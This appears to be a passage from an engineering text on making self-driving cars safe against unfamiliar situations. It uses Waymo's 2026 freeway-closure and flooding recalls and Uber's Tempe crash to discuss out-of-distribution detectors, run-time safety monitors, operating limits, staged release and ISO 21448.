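In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo gave two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

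Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three came after another software update on 6 November, which *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

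California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave as its reasons that three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to 5 November. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed.

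If a car enters a closed lane to avoid something else, the problem is a combination of two familiar conditions. Testers could have paired different layouts of cones and signs with other hazards, such as a vehicle cutting in, and varied the spacing of the cones to find where the car stops recognising a closure. Waymo knew after April that closures were a problem, so the later incidents can't be blamed on a factor that nobody had thought of. A developer can know about a kind of input, release a fix and still have a system that mishandles some versions of it.

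### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's confidence in its answer. If a classifier gives its three classes probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the input counts as familiar, while 45%, 35% and 20% might trigger an alarm. This fails when a network assigns high confidence to inputs far from its training data, which Hein and colleagues showed can happen. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal values for the new input are from those for training examples.

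The engineer usually sets the threshold using ordinary data, for example so that 5% of ordinary inputs raise an alarm. A more sensitive threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, compared detectors for a standard ImageNet classifier. Their own method, SCALE, adjusts the strength of the network's internal values before calculating the score. With 5% false alarms, the detectors missed these percentages of unfamiliar images:

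| Score | New kinds of object, similar to the known ones | Very different images, such as textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| highest class confidence | 66 | 51 |
| SCALE | 60 | 17 |

SCALE detects images that look very different from the training data much better than simple confidence does, but it still misses more than half of those that look similar. The results on similar images are probably the better guide to performance on a street, where most of a rare scene looks ordinary.

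These benchmarks also count an image as unfamiliar when it shows a new kind of object. But a system may correctly recognise a person in a mascot costume as a pedestrian even if the detector raises an alarm, and it can misread a familiar scene. An alarm is therefore only indirect evidence of an error.

### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Better engineering can improve these figures, but there is a mathematical limit to what training on ordinary data can achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if unfamiliar inputs may overlap with ordinary ones, no method that learns only from ordinary examples can approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however many examples it is trained on.

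A simple case shows why. Suppose each input is one number, ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in service are novel. Consider two possible worlds:

- **Novel inputs lie between 2 and 3.** The best detector accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors.
- **Novel inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.** The best detector flags that whole range. It wrongly flags a fifth of the ordinary inputs, which is 10% of all inputs, but accepting the range would miss every novel input, which is 50%.

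The ordinary examples are the same in both worlds, so the learning method cannot distinguish them, however many training examples it gets. Flagging the range from 0.8 to 1 causes unnecessary errors in the first world, while accepting it leads to poor performance in the second.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector comes from a family of limited complexity. They found that it is learnable under some conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs and the model is flexible enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this result offers little practical reassurance.

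A detector can still work very well against particular kinds of novelty, but its designers need good reasons to expect those kinds. If they choose its settings using images of house numbers and random noise, they are making an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and street scenes may not fit it.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a good detector has trouble with very rare inputs. Suppose 10 inputs in a million are novel, and the detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million inputs, it produces:

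- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 105,000, with the detection rate unchanged.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off six false alarms a minute. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but successive pictures aren't independent, so an unusual but harmless billboard could set off the alarm in all of them. The car also keeps moving while the software waits, and at about 44 mph it travelled nearly 20 metres during the one-second delay in Uber's software.

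Whether 10,000 false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If it saves the images for engineers to examine later, that many may be acceptable in exchange for catching nine or ten novel inputs. If it slows down a little, passengers may put up with a few false alarms. If it brakes hard each time, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the detector prevents, and developers will be tempted to ignore or delay the alarms. A detector therefore needs a response that keeps people safe when an input is novel without causing too much harm or disruption when the alarm is false.

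In another Waymo case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car, but did not stop it from driving on.

### A simple component that can take over

In run-time assurance, a simpler system monitors the learned one and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, which has a learned controller for normal operation, a monitor, a verified safe controller, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. Engineers don't have to predict every input that could mislead the learned controller, because the monitor checks for danger, whatever its cause. For example, a car about to hit an obstacle should brake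 whatever the obstacle is.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe controller might simply brake. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 33 metres. If the gap falls to that distance and the learned controller is still not braking, the monitor has to take over. On a slippery road where the car can brake only half as hard, the distance rises to 61 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would then act far too late, although its program is correct.

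The Tempe car had a system of roughly this kind, automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

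These results are encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also reports that the system worked for pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce the speed by at most 28 mph, or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at just under 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on, so those limits suggest an impact at about 14 to 16 mph rather than below 10. Even so, an impact at that speed would have been much less dangerous than the real one.

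Adding a second system is also difficult because it can conflict with the first. Volvo and Uber considered their two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. A monitor needs working sensors and clear authority over the controls, and engineers have to test it together with the system it overrides.

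The monitor must also detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a monitor for a self-driving car often needs AI to see the surrounding traffic, so it may share the weakness it is meant to protect against. They recommend several layers of protection, in which simpler or different systems guard a monitor that uses learned perception. This is most convincing when the layers use different sensors and methods. A lidar-based brake that reacts to any large object in the road can respond to a mascot without recognising it. But if both layers learned to recognise pedestrians from the same images, they may well miss the same person.

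Zheng and colleagues add that a learned component should pass on its uncertainty and report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. This helps only if the next component handles the report sensibly. Uber's software had a category for unknown objects, but it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

### Limits on where and when the system works

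A developer can also keep the system away from situations it handles badly. On the day of the flooded-road incident, Waymo removed some roads and weather conditions from its approved operating conditions while it worked on a permanent solution. A restriction like this can take effect much faster than a retrained model, and it doesn't require engineers to fully understand the fault.

Restricting a system to certain conditions requires a reliable way to tell when it is about to leave them. Uber's software enforced its geographical limit by starting only on a mapped route. The company also prohibited driving in heavy rain or snow, but left the operator to enforce that rule. A limit is easiest to enforce if the system can check it against a map, a clock or a weather report. A rule such as "avoid construction zones" is harder to enforce because the car must first recognise a construction zone.

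Waymo's June changes partly addressed this by using better information about planned closures, so a car doesn't have to recognise every closure from its cameras. But that information won't cover a highway patrol car slowing traffic without notice. The strictest option is to exclude the whole type of road, as California did with freeways. That works even when the individual hazard is unpredictable, but it also rules out much ordinary driving that the cars may have handled well.

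### Starting small

Staged release limits how many people an untested input can harm before the developer responds. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, and engineers need 20 days to find and fix the problem after it first appears. During those 20 days, the situation would recur an average of 0.2 times in a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day and ten times in a fleet that drives 500,000.

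Waymo enters new cities in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Regulators can also widen permission gradually. Until the California DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company's cars in Northern California could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

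Staged release protects people only if the early stages resemble the later ones. A trial in a dry city provides little evidence about driving in snow. A larger fleet can also fail in new ways, as the power cut showed. Waymo had set up its confirmation requests during early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Requests from a few cars at once would not have overwhelmed the remote workers, so a small fleet could have run for years without revealing the problem. Staged release therefore also needs stress tests at the fleet's planned future size.

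### Returning surprises to the test set

When something unexpected happens in service, the developer can add it to the tests for every later version. A model may learn to handle that exact scene and still fail on a slightly different one, so the tests need to include variations of it. For the freeway closures, the tests could vary the cone layout, signs, light and nearby traffic. The combination and boundary methods suit this work because engineers now know some of the factors to vary.

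They should keep part of the family out of training, as with any test set, and run enough tests. If a car used to enter a closed lane in one out of 1,000 encounters, then by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 random encounters without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower.

Field monitoring also has to detect surprises, some of which are easy to miss. A car that enters a closed freeway lane is easy to spot, but one that detects a pedestrian half a second late may leave no sign that anything went wrong. A log of only crashes and alarms will miss many such cases. Developers can look for more of them by recording near misses, sudden corrections and disagreements between sensors, or by examining a random sample of uneventful driving.

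Some repairs change how the organisation around the model operates. After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should make another backlog less likely, but only a large outage or a realistic load test can show how well they work.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

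The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), connects many of these activities. It concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the designers overlooked a situation or a sensor performs poorly in low sun. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | area 1 | area 2 |
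| **Unknown** | area 4 | area 3 |

The developer first analyses and tests the known hazardous scenarios in area 2, then improves the system or restricts its use. For area 3, the developer looks for hazards the analysis missed, for example through long road tests and randomised simulations. A scenario found this way moves to area 2, then to area 1 once the system handles it safely. The search continues after release through field monitoring.

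The standard requires the developer to define an acceptable level of risk and provide evidence that the remaining risk is within it. It does not require the developer to empty area 3. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the evidence about area 3 has the same weaknesses as other estimates of rare failures.

"Known" also refers to what the developer has analysed, not to what people in general know. Everyone knows that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks, but in Tempe the software's design did not include that scenario. Calling it an unknown hazard would therefore be as much a criticism of the developer's analysis as a description of the hazard.

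### A safe fallback has to exist

All these safeguards depend on the system having something safer to do once they detect a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby classify a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure. A single car can often fail safely by pulling over, but stopping in a freeway lane is much less safe, and many cars stopping at once can block a city's junctions. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a backup that can keep flying and land it.

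A person can be the fallback only if they are ready to act. Uber relied on its operator to handle emergencies, but for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The software did not warn her when it first detected the emergency. Its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, which would have left even an attentive person almost no time to react.

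Remote workers have more time to help if the car can wait safely, but they need a working connection, enough information and enough colleagues. One power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, although engineers often treat requests for help as independent. The fallback therefore needs its own boundary, stress and combination tests, including some in which the same event disrupts the learned system and disables or overloads the fallback.
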